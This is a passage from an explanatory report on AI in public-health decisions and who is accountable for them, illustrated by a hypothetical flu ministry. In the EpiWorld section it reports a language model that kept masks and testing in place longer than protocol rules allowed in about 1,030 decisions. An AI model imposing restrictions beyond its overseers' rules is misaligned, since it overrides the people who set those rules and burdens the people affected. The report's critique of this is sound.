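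Some participants forecast the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) instead of forecasting cases and deaths directly. A simulation then converted their predictions into forecasts of cases and deaths. This worked about as well as direct forecasting for cases but worse for deaths, possibly because participants could not see or adjust the resulting death forecasts.

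Bosse and colleagues cite a study in which a combination of human forecasts of influenza beat computer models in the 2014/15 and 2015/16 American seasons. Models have improved since then, but no single model is the most accurate in every setting. *EpiWorld*, published in October 2026, tested a new forecasting model on simulated influenza. The new model's error at the peak was about 4% smaller than that of the closest competitor, but its average error was slightly larger. On real COVID-19 data from the Omicron wave, an older statistical model had a smaller error at the peak than the new model (0.310 against 0.414).

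People's time is the main cost. Earlier studies sometimes had fewer than ten active forecasters, and someone has to keep them interested every week.

### Testing proposed measures in a simulated epidemic

Forecasting is only one part of EpiWorld, which also proposes measures against an epidemic. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. Fixed rules from public health protocols determine which measures the current situation allows.
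2. Standard epidemiological tools estimate how fast the disease is spreading and how severe it is.
3. A language model proposes measures for each region and explains its reasons.
4. A disease model, which has learned from past data, predicts cases, hospitalisations and deaths under those measures.
5. After a batch of simulated epidemics, another program writes down lessons, which can adjust the estimates in step 2 but not the rules in step 1.

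Over eight weeks of simulated influenza, EpiWorld's measures reduced hospitalisations by 33.0% compared with the policy in the historical data, while the best competing method reduced them by 20.9%. On the Omicron data, the reductions were 59.3% and 37.5%. Part of the advantage came from better timing, since a simple rule that used equally strict measures achieved a much smaller reduction.

The 59.3% is the least certain of these results. EpiWorld chose its measures using the same disease model that then scored them, so it could have exploited that model's errors. Memon and colleagues checked for this on simulated COVID-19 by running the measures in a separate simulator, where the reduction was slightly larger (25.5% against 22.0%). They couldn't repeat the check on the Omicron data because those data come from a real winter, which can't be rerun with different measures.

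Lessons from one epidemic can also mislead in another. When EpiWorld applied lessons from Omicron to a simulated first wave, its response was too weak and the results were 12.1% worse.

Experts write the protocols behind the rules in step 1 and are supposed to approve the final recommendations. Across 2,640 decisions on the American data, 59% of the proposals stayed within the rules. In another 39%, or about 1,030 decisions, the language model kept masks and testing in place for longer than the rules allowed. Only the remaining 2%, about 53 decisions, counted as unsafe and went to the list for human approval.

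Memon and colleagues consider the 1,030 departures harmless because masks and testing impose almost no burden. That is a value judgement, and a school that had to keep testing its pupils might disagree. A health ministry using such a system should let its own experts decide which departures need approval. The tests used past data and simulators, so they don't show whether officials would examine the 53 proposals carefully or accept the others without checking them.

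The flu ministry also couldn't yet use EpiWorld to answer its main question, which is how evening clinics compare with antivirals in care homes. EpiWorld's influenza version lets users vary only the strength of public advice and the level of vaccination.

### Setting the weights before the search

EpiWorld's tests judged measures by hospitalisations alone. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, add cost and public preferences, and make users choose how much each should count. They demonstrated the method on harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation, not on health policy. A set of measures gets the score

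*F* = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

*M* is the reduction in harm, *C* is the cost, *D* is public support, and the other three letters are the weights. To estimate *M*, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A second model, adjusted to imitate the public's ratings, then rates how severe and widespread the harm is in each version. Experts rate the cost of each measure from 1 to 3, and members of the public rate how much they agree with the measure and how urgent it is.

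The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways, which is too many to test. A genetic algorithm starts with random combinations, scores them, mixes the better ones and makes a few random changes, then repeats the process until it stops finding improvements. It may miss the best combination, but it usually finds several good ones.

| Weight on harm, cost and public support | Average number of measures | Fall in severity on a 5-point scale |
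|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 100%, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

With half the weight on harm and a quarter each on cost and support, five measures achieved about 90% of the reduction that eleven did. The list is short under equal weights partly because the formula adds up the costs but averages public support. Every extra measure raises the total cost, and even a popular one can hardly raise average support.

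EpiWorld's disease model learns from surveillance or simulator data, whereas *M* measures only how harmful a story seems. Raters barely agreed with each other about the stories (agreement was 0.07 in the larger set of ratings), so *M* imitates an average that few of them share. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measure perceived harm, and treat the results as a starting point for deliberation.

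Experts have more power in this method than the weights suggest, because the algorithm excludes any measure that even one expert rates as legally or technically impossible. This rule removed 9 of the 31 measures against political manipulation. The experts were the paper's authors, and they agreed only moderately. A ministry could reduce the risk of a mistaken veto by requiring a written reason and a second opinion.

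The flu ministry wouldn't need a genetic algorithm, because five options allow only 32 combinations. But it could borrow the practice of running the ranking under several sets of weights. Officials who see the results of each set are more likely to notice a goal they forgot to include.

### Panels that hear AI as one voice

A committee can treat the model's ranking as one contribution among several. Each member first writes down a ranking and reasons, and the chair then presents the model's ranking in the same format. The members discuss all the rankings, and only they vote. Using a panel protects against a single reviewer's narrow view, since a carer may notice a problem that a virologist would miss. The procedure resembles the co-reasoning that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose for clinicians.

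There is little direct evidence that combining model output with the judgement of an expert panel leads to better policy. RAND researchers suggest that AI could prepare better discussion drafts for policy workshops and revise them during the session, but their small test covered only the drafting. A panel also takes a lot of working time, about 28 hours for seven people who meet for half a day.

The order in which rankings are presented also matters. If the chair presents the model's ranking first, it may anchor all the members at once. If the model is given the members' rankings first, its ranking may simply match theirs, as often seemed to happen in the trial by Everett and colleagues. If four of the seven members prepared with the same chatbot, the panel will in effect hear the AI's view five times, once from the model and once from each of those members.

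### Measures that support any arrangement

Software should check that every cited source exists before a reviewer opens the document, so the reviewer can spend their time checking whether the sources support the claims. Accuracy cues can also direct reviewers' attention to doubtful passages, as they did for physicians in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues.

Managers can measure a reviewer's performance by planting errors. Suppose the ministry inserts 20 mistakes into its evidence summaries, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 9 real ones. The reviewer seems to catch about 60% of errors, so the summaries probably contained around 15 real errors, of which about 6 remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the number of real errors could be between about 11 and 25. Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert when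 real ones are rare. However, someone has to remove every planted error before publication, and the catch rate for planted errors is a poor guide to how many real errors a reviewer will catch if the real ones are harder to spot.

Finally, the ministry should keep the prompts, the documents given to the model, the model version, every change a reviewer made and every analysis an agent tried, including those it discarded. These records cost little to store, but they help only if someone has time to read them.

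### Choosing arrangements for the flu ministry

No single arrangement suits all of the ministry's work.

| Part of the work | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | Two models from different companies work in parallel, and a person settles disagreements |
| Copying numbers from the thirty studies | An analyst approves each number beside the paper |
| Estimating the vaccine's effect this winter | A virologist records a figure first, and a statistician settles any difference from the model's |
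| Forecasting weekly admissions | The ministry pools the planner's forecast with those of several models |
| Sorting the 4,000 consultation replies | Officials list themes from a random sample before they see Consult's list |
| Listing policy options | Nurses, carers and officials write their own options before they see the model's five |
| Sending text-message reminders | Staff check every message at first, then audit a fixed number each month |
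| Choosing between the clinics and the antivirals | A panel discusses the ranking under several sets of weights, and the minister decides |

The ministry should first test both screening models on studies known to be eligible, because the person who settles disagreements will never see a study that both models reject. The reminders need the least supervision, since a message to the wrong patient does little harm and checking 300 reminders at a minute each would take five hours.

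Experts should spend the most time on the vaccine estimate, and the ministry should settle it before the panel meets, because the question the panel has to answer depends on it. If the figure is 60%, the antivirals are the better choice only if preventing a care-home admission is worth more than 1.2 times as much as preventing an ordinary one. If the figure is 40%, that threshold falls to 0.8.

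## Who answers for the decision

The flu ministry can divide its work among analysts, panels and models and still leave open who answers for it when it goes wrong. At least five parties contribute to the decision: the analyst who reviewed the AI's output, the minister or senior official who approved the plan, the ministry itself, the contractor that set up the software, and the company that developed the model. To choose fairly among them, an inquiry would need to find out what each one knew, what each could have changed, and what consequences each could face.

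### The five candidates

The reviewer may be the only person who has read the whole output, but often knows little about the tool, such as how many errors it made in testing. A reviewer can correct a sentence or refuse to sign, but usually can't extend the deadline, hire a virologist or get rid of the software. Yet reviewers are easy to hold responsible, because a manager can discipline them and a licensing board can investigate those who are doctors. This can make them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who are blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

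Ministers are in almost the opposite position. They know only what is in a short briefing, which may not mention that AI wrote the evidence summary, but they can change the plan, the deadline and the number of reviewers. The consequences they face are mostly political and come late, because the ministry learns how many admissions the clinics prevented only after the winter. By then the minister may have another job.

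The ministry can collect error rates over thousands of cases, which can give it more information than any of its employees has. It also chooses the tool and sets the workload. Courts can cancel its decisions or order it to pay. In Australia, the Robodebt system averaged welfare recipients' incomes to calculate what they supposedly owed. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) reports that courts found the system illegal and the government compensated many of the victims.

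A contractor knows how it configured the software, and one with several customers may be the first to see that they all have the same problem. The National Health Law Program, an American advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Deloitte's defective eligibility software had caused many Texans to wrongly lose Medicaid. Twenty other states used the software. The FTC has not acted on the complaint, according to Diane Hoffmann's article for the Petrie-Flom Center. A state can demand repairs or a refund if its contract allows, but patients have no contract with Deloitte.

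The developer knows the model's general weaknesses and can fix them for every customer, but it doesn't know that a ministry is about to rely on one vaccine figure. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for harm from defective software even if they weren't careless. Courts can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or the technology makes proof too difficult, as Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It would help a patient injured by faulty software, but not a ministry that wasted its budget. It is also unclear whether one false sentence makes a language model defective when the developer has told users to check its output.

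### Reasons and records in American law

American courts usually review what an agency did without deciding which official was at fault. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Under the *Chenery* doctrine, a court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply new ones later. The judge in *Hennepin County v. HHS* applied this kind of review to the notices with invented citations.

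An agency can't escape responsibility by blaming the software either. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, according to McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* reports that two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, had put descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion. When the grantees sued, the government argued that any discrimination against particular viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing.

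Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". According to SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*, DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. McMahon permanently blocked the cancellations in May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports.

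The ruling is good evidence that an American agency will have to answer for what its software does, but it doesn't establish how carefully officials must check the output. McMahon found that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Careful human review of every grant would not have fixed either problem.

A dispute about HHS's audits bears more directly on who answers for the decision. Organisations that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year must have that spending audited. In May 2026, HHS announced the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative (AERO), which uses AI to analyse at least five years of these audits from all 50 states. HHS found that hundreds of grantees had not submitted required audits, and that some had left serious weaknesses unfixed for five years or more. It promised to work with grantees willing to fix the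 problems. It may withhold payments from the rest, refuse to cover their costs, end their grants or bar them from future funding.

An article in the National Law Review, written from the hospitals' side, argues that AERO is open to challenge. It describes the analysis as "re-scoring" old audits. The article argues that if HHS is judging hospitals by a new standard, it should have published the standard and invited comments first. A hospital that satisfied its auditors years ago could now fail to meet a standard that didn't exist then. And if HHS penalises a state, hospitals that receive federal money through the state could lose funding even if they did nothing wrong.

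HHS's announcement mentions analysis but not scoring, so the two sides may disagree about what the software does as well as whether it is lawful. HHS has not publicly explained the method. A second article in the National Law Review advises hospitals to use freedom of information law to request the method and any validation studies before they reply to HHS.

The hospitals' case is much stronger for some penalties than for others. If the software finds that a hospital's audit is two years late, an official can confirm this by looking for the audit, and HHS can give the missing audit as its reason. But suppose the software rates a hospital as high-risk because of a pattern across five years of audits, and HHS withholds payment because of the rating. If no official can explain the pattern, HHS has no reason that a court could examine. An AI flag can justify opening an investigation, but HHS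 would need to find its own evidence before imposing a penalty.

### Delegated and fettered discretion in UK law

British courts also ask whether the right person made the decision. When Parliament gives a power to a minister, only the minister or the department's officials may use it, unless the law allows them to delegate it. Whoever uses it must consider each case and may not "fetter" their discretion by following a policy blindly. Zerilli and colleagues think that relying uncritically on an algorithm probably breaks these rules. An official who always follows the department's own algorithm fetters their discretion, and one who always follows an outside company's software has in effect delegated the decision to that company.

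Suppose the law lets officials offer free flu vaccination at home to anyone with a good reason, and the software recommends refusing everyone under 65. A 50-year-old writes to apply because she can't leave her disabled mother, and an official follows the software's recommendation without reading her letter. The official has acted unlawfully even if the software's recommendations are right 99% of the time. A court would usually order the ministry to decide again, so the woman might have her reasons properly considered and still be refused.

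The word "probably" is needed because Zerilli and colleagues cite no British ruling on automation bias. They reviewed government use of AI in six other countries and found that it had not become a major legal concern in any of them.

Their practical advice also conflicts with the law if an agency applies it too widely. They recommend preventing staff from interfering with a machine's output where the machine is clearly better than people. An agency that did this for a whole discretionary decision would be fettering its officials' discretion by design. The advice works for parts of a decision that involve no discretion, such as adding up an applicant's income.

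### Automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for example where a national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Green objects that an agency can get around such rules by having an official approve everything.

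In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies that score people to deny responsibility for decisions based on those scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

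The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that scores applicants for home care. If officials follow the score in 99 cases out of 100, Article 22 may cover the score even though officials sign the decisions. The court did not specify how heavily a decision must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, so records of how often officials depart from the score could become important evidence.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). It must also give them the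 necessary support, which could include enough time, though Article 26 sets no minimum.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the August 2026 deadline that Dennstädt and colleagues give. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use, unless the design changes significantly. A health ministry that buys eligibility software in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 26 applies. The ministry must already support its staff in learning about AI, according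 to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and its *Essential Services* web page.

| Use of AI | Classification |
|---|---|
| Deciding which eligible people get scarce hours of home care | High-risk |
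| Inviting people to cancer screening after checking that they are eligible | High-risk |
| Answering an official's legal questions about someone's application for care benefits | High-risk |
| Summarising medical reports for an official who must also review the relevant information in them | Listed, but exempt |
| Identifying people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | Not high-risk under this category |
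| Checking claims under private health insurance | Not high-risk under this category |

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's legal risk classification, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. This closes a loophole in the GDPR, whose rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing.

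The exemption for summaries partly reopens the question of who answers for the decision, because it depends on the official checking the reports. If the official reads only the summary, the software has in practice decided the case. The exclusion of private insurance claims is also surprising after the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, since a European insurer could use a tool like the one in that case without these duties unless another part of the law covered it.

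For the flu ministry, the AI Act would treat software that decides who gets vaccinated at home as high-risk. The ranked list of policy options probably would not be high-risk, because this category concerns individual people's access to services. So although the Act would regulate a tool that refused one patient, it probably would not regulate a summary that led the ministry to spend 30 million euros on the wrong measure.

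### High-impact AI in the American government

Under the Trump administration's April 2025 rules for federal agencies, AI is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who use them. Where appropriate, agencies must also give the people affected access to a prompt human review and an appeal. Agencies had until early April 2026 to stop using systems that didn't meet these requirements.

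Of HHS's nearly 450 uses of AI, only two are on its high-impact list, and neither was in operation when HHS published the inventory. One would help vet adults who want to care for migrant children in government custody. By comparison, high-impact uses make up 23% of the inventory at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop.

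HHS's low number of high-impact uses doesn't prove that it misclassified any, and NASA lists only one out of 425. But under the rules, uses with a significant effect on human health and safety are presumed to be high-impact, and much of HHS's work has such an effect. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

In 2024, HHS applied an earlier version of the high-impact label to four uses, none of which is on the new list. One is a system from the software company Palantir that extracts information about the parents of children whom border officials separated from their families. HHS decided that the system only copies data from notices and so isn't a principal basis for any decision. That argument is reasonable if someone checks the data against the notices, but otherwise a missed name could affect a family as much as a wrong decision would.

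Another of the four would use generative AI to do "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays from future health workers. HHS doesn't even list it as presumed to be high-impact. That classification is harder to defend, because applicants with a low first score might never get a careful reading.

The American "high-impact" label therefore depends on how much officials rely on a tool's output, and the agency judges this itself. An agency that believes its reviewers are thorough can decide that a tool is not high-impact and so avoid the testing and monitoring that might show otherwise.

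### Whether to use AI at all

In the same article, Hoffmann argues that federal impact assessments start too late, since they assume that the agency will use AI and only ask how to reduce the risks. Hoffmann wants agencies to decide first whether AI should be used for the decision at all, by examining five factors:

1. the interests at stake, including who could be harmed
2. the nature of the decision, including its value judgements and the procedures it requires
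3. the technology's abilities, limits and typical errors
4. the role of people, and whether they keep the authority that the law gives them
5. the legal constraints, such as civil rights law and due process

If an agency concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks for a high-impact decision, it should ask the public to comment on its assessment.

Text-message reminders would easily pass this test, but software that rejects requests for vaccination at home might not. The people affected are ill or have caring duties, the decision requires judgement about unusual circumstances, and an official who copies the software's output may be giving up authority that the law assigned to them. The ministry could let the software approve clear cases and leave every possible refusal to people.

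The framework's main weakness is that it has no thresholds or weights, so two agencies could consider the same five factors and reach opposite conclusions. The agency also assesses its own plan, perhaps after it has spent money on the software. Green's proposal is stricter on both points, because it requires evidence that the tool helps people decide and lets the public or an elected body refuse permission. But Hoffmann's framework covers more fully the question of who may lawfully make the decision, which accuracy tests can't establish.

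### Liability for institutions or individuals

It makes most sense to hold the institution liable because it chooses the tool, sets the workload and can afford to pay. For similar reasons, the Lancet Viewpoint would move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. The best objection is that the public ultimately pays when a public body is liable. A fine of 15 million euros would cost the flu ministry as much as evening clinics that prevent 1,500 admissions, while the officials who bought the software would lose nothing. It would often be better to make public bodies reopen past cases or stop using the tool.

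Individual liability gives the person who signs a reason to read carefully. Zerilli and colleagues found some evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, because people examine an algorithm's output more critically when they have to answer for the decision.

The best objection to individual liability is that fear of blame also distorts judgement. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom said they practised defensively because of legal pressure. The survey covered only one country and was not about AI. But an AI recommendation could make the problem worse, since a doctor might be blamed for following it when it was wrong or rejecting it when it was right.

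Madeira and colleagues would divide responsibility according to who controlled the risk and could have prevented the harm. Developers would answer for design and foreseeable misuse, institutions for training, local testing and monitoring, and clinicians for their judgement about the patient. They also want clinicians in high-stakes cases to record their reasons for following the AI as well as for overriding it. This is a good idea because requiring reasons only for overrides makes agreement the easier choice.

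Their proposal is about psychiatry and is not current law. The European Commission proposed common rules to help people prove negligence involving AI, but listed them for withdrawal in 2025, so claimants depend mostly on national law. Dividing responsibility could also make it harder for an injured patient to identify the right defendant, since each party can blame the others and the patient has none of their records.

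It would be simpler for the patient if the institution had to pay first and could then recover the money from a contractor or developer at fault. The reviewer would still have to explain what they checked. Personal penalties would make sense for a reviewer who had enough time and claimed to have read a file they never opened, but not for one who made an honest mistake with only two minutes to review a case.

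### A false claim at the flu ministry

Suppose the AI's evidence summary tells the ministry that the flu vaccine is 60% effective in a winter when the right figure is 40%. The summary cites a real study, but from a year when the vaccine matched the virus better. The minister chooses the evening clinics, which prevent 500 fewer admissions than the antivirals would have for the same money.

An inquiry finds that the analyst, who had two days to check thirty studies, confirmed that the cited study existed and contained the figure. A virologist had emailed the head of the unit to warn about the poor match, but the head did not pass the warning on. The contractor had told the ministry that in its own tests one in twenty figures was wrong. At that rate, and with one figure from each study, the summary had about a 79% chance of containing at least one error.

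The analyst missed the error but had little chance of finding it. The head of the unit bears the most responsibility, having had the warning and the power to stop the plan. The ministry also bears a lot of responsibility, because it knew the error rate and still allowed only two days for checking. The contractor disclosed the problem, so it is much less to blame than if it had hidden the test results. The developer could not have known which winter the ministry was planning for.

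The minister did not know about the email, but still has to answer to parliament for the choice and for a ministry where such a warning could get lost.

The legal tests would provide little accountability. In the United States, the virologist's email would be strong evidence that the agency had ignored an important part of the problem, but courts often refuse to review how an agency divides a general budget. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court declined to review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because Congress had left that spending to the agency. In Britain, a minister who read the options and chose one after thinking about it has probably not fettered their discretion or delegated the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, because the ministry made no decision about a particular person.

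A patient who went to hospital with flu would also struggle to win compensation, because nobody can tell which patients would have stayed well if the minister had chosen the antivirals.

If the same ministry had used software to refuse one man vaccination at home, he could ask for reasons, challenge the refusal in court and perhaps rely on Article 22. But the main remedy for the choice between the clinics and the antivirals is political, and parliament can use it only if it finds out what happened. Its members would need the summary, the virologist's email and the contractor's test results, which the ministry may not want to publish.
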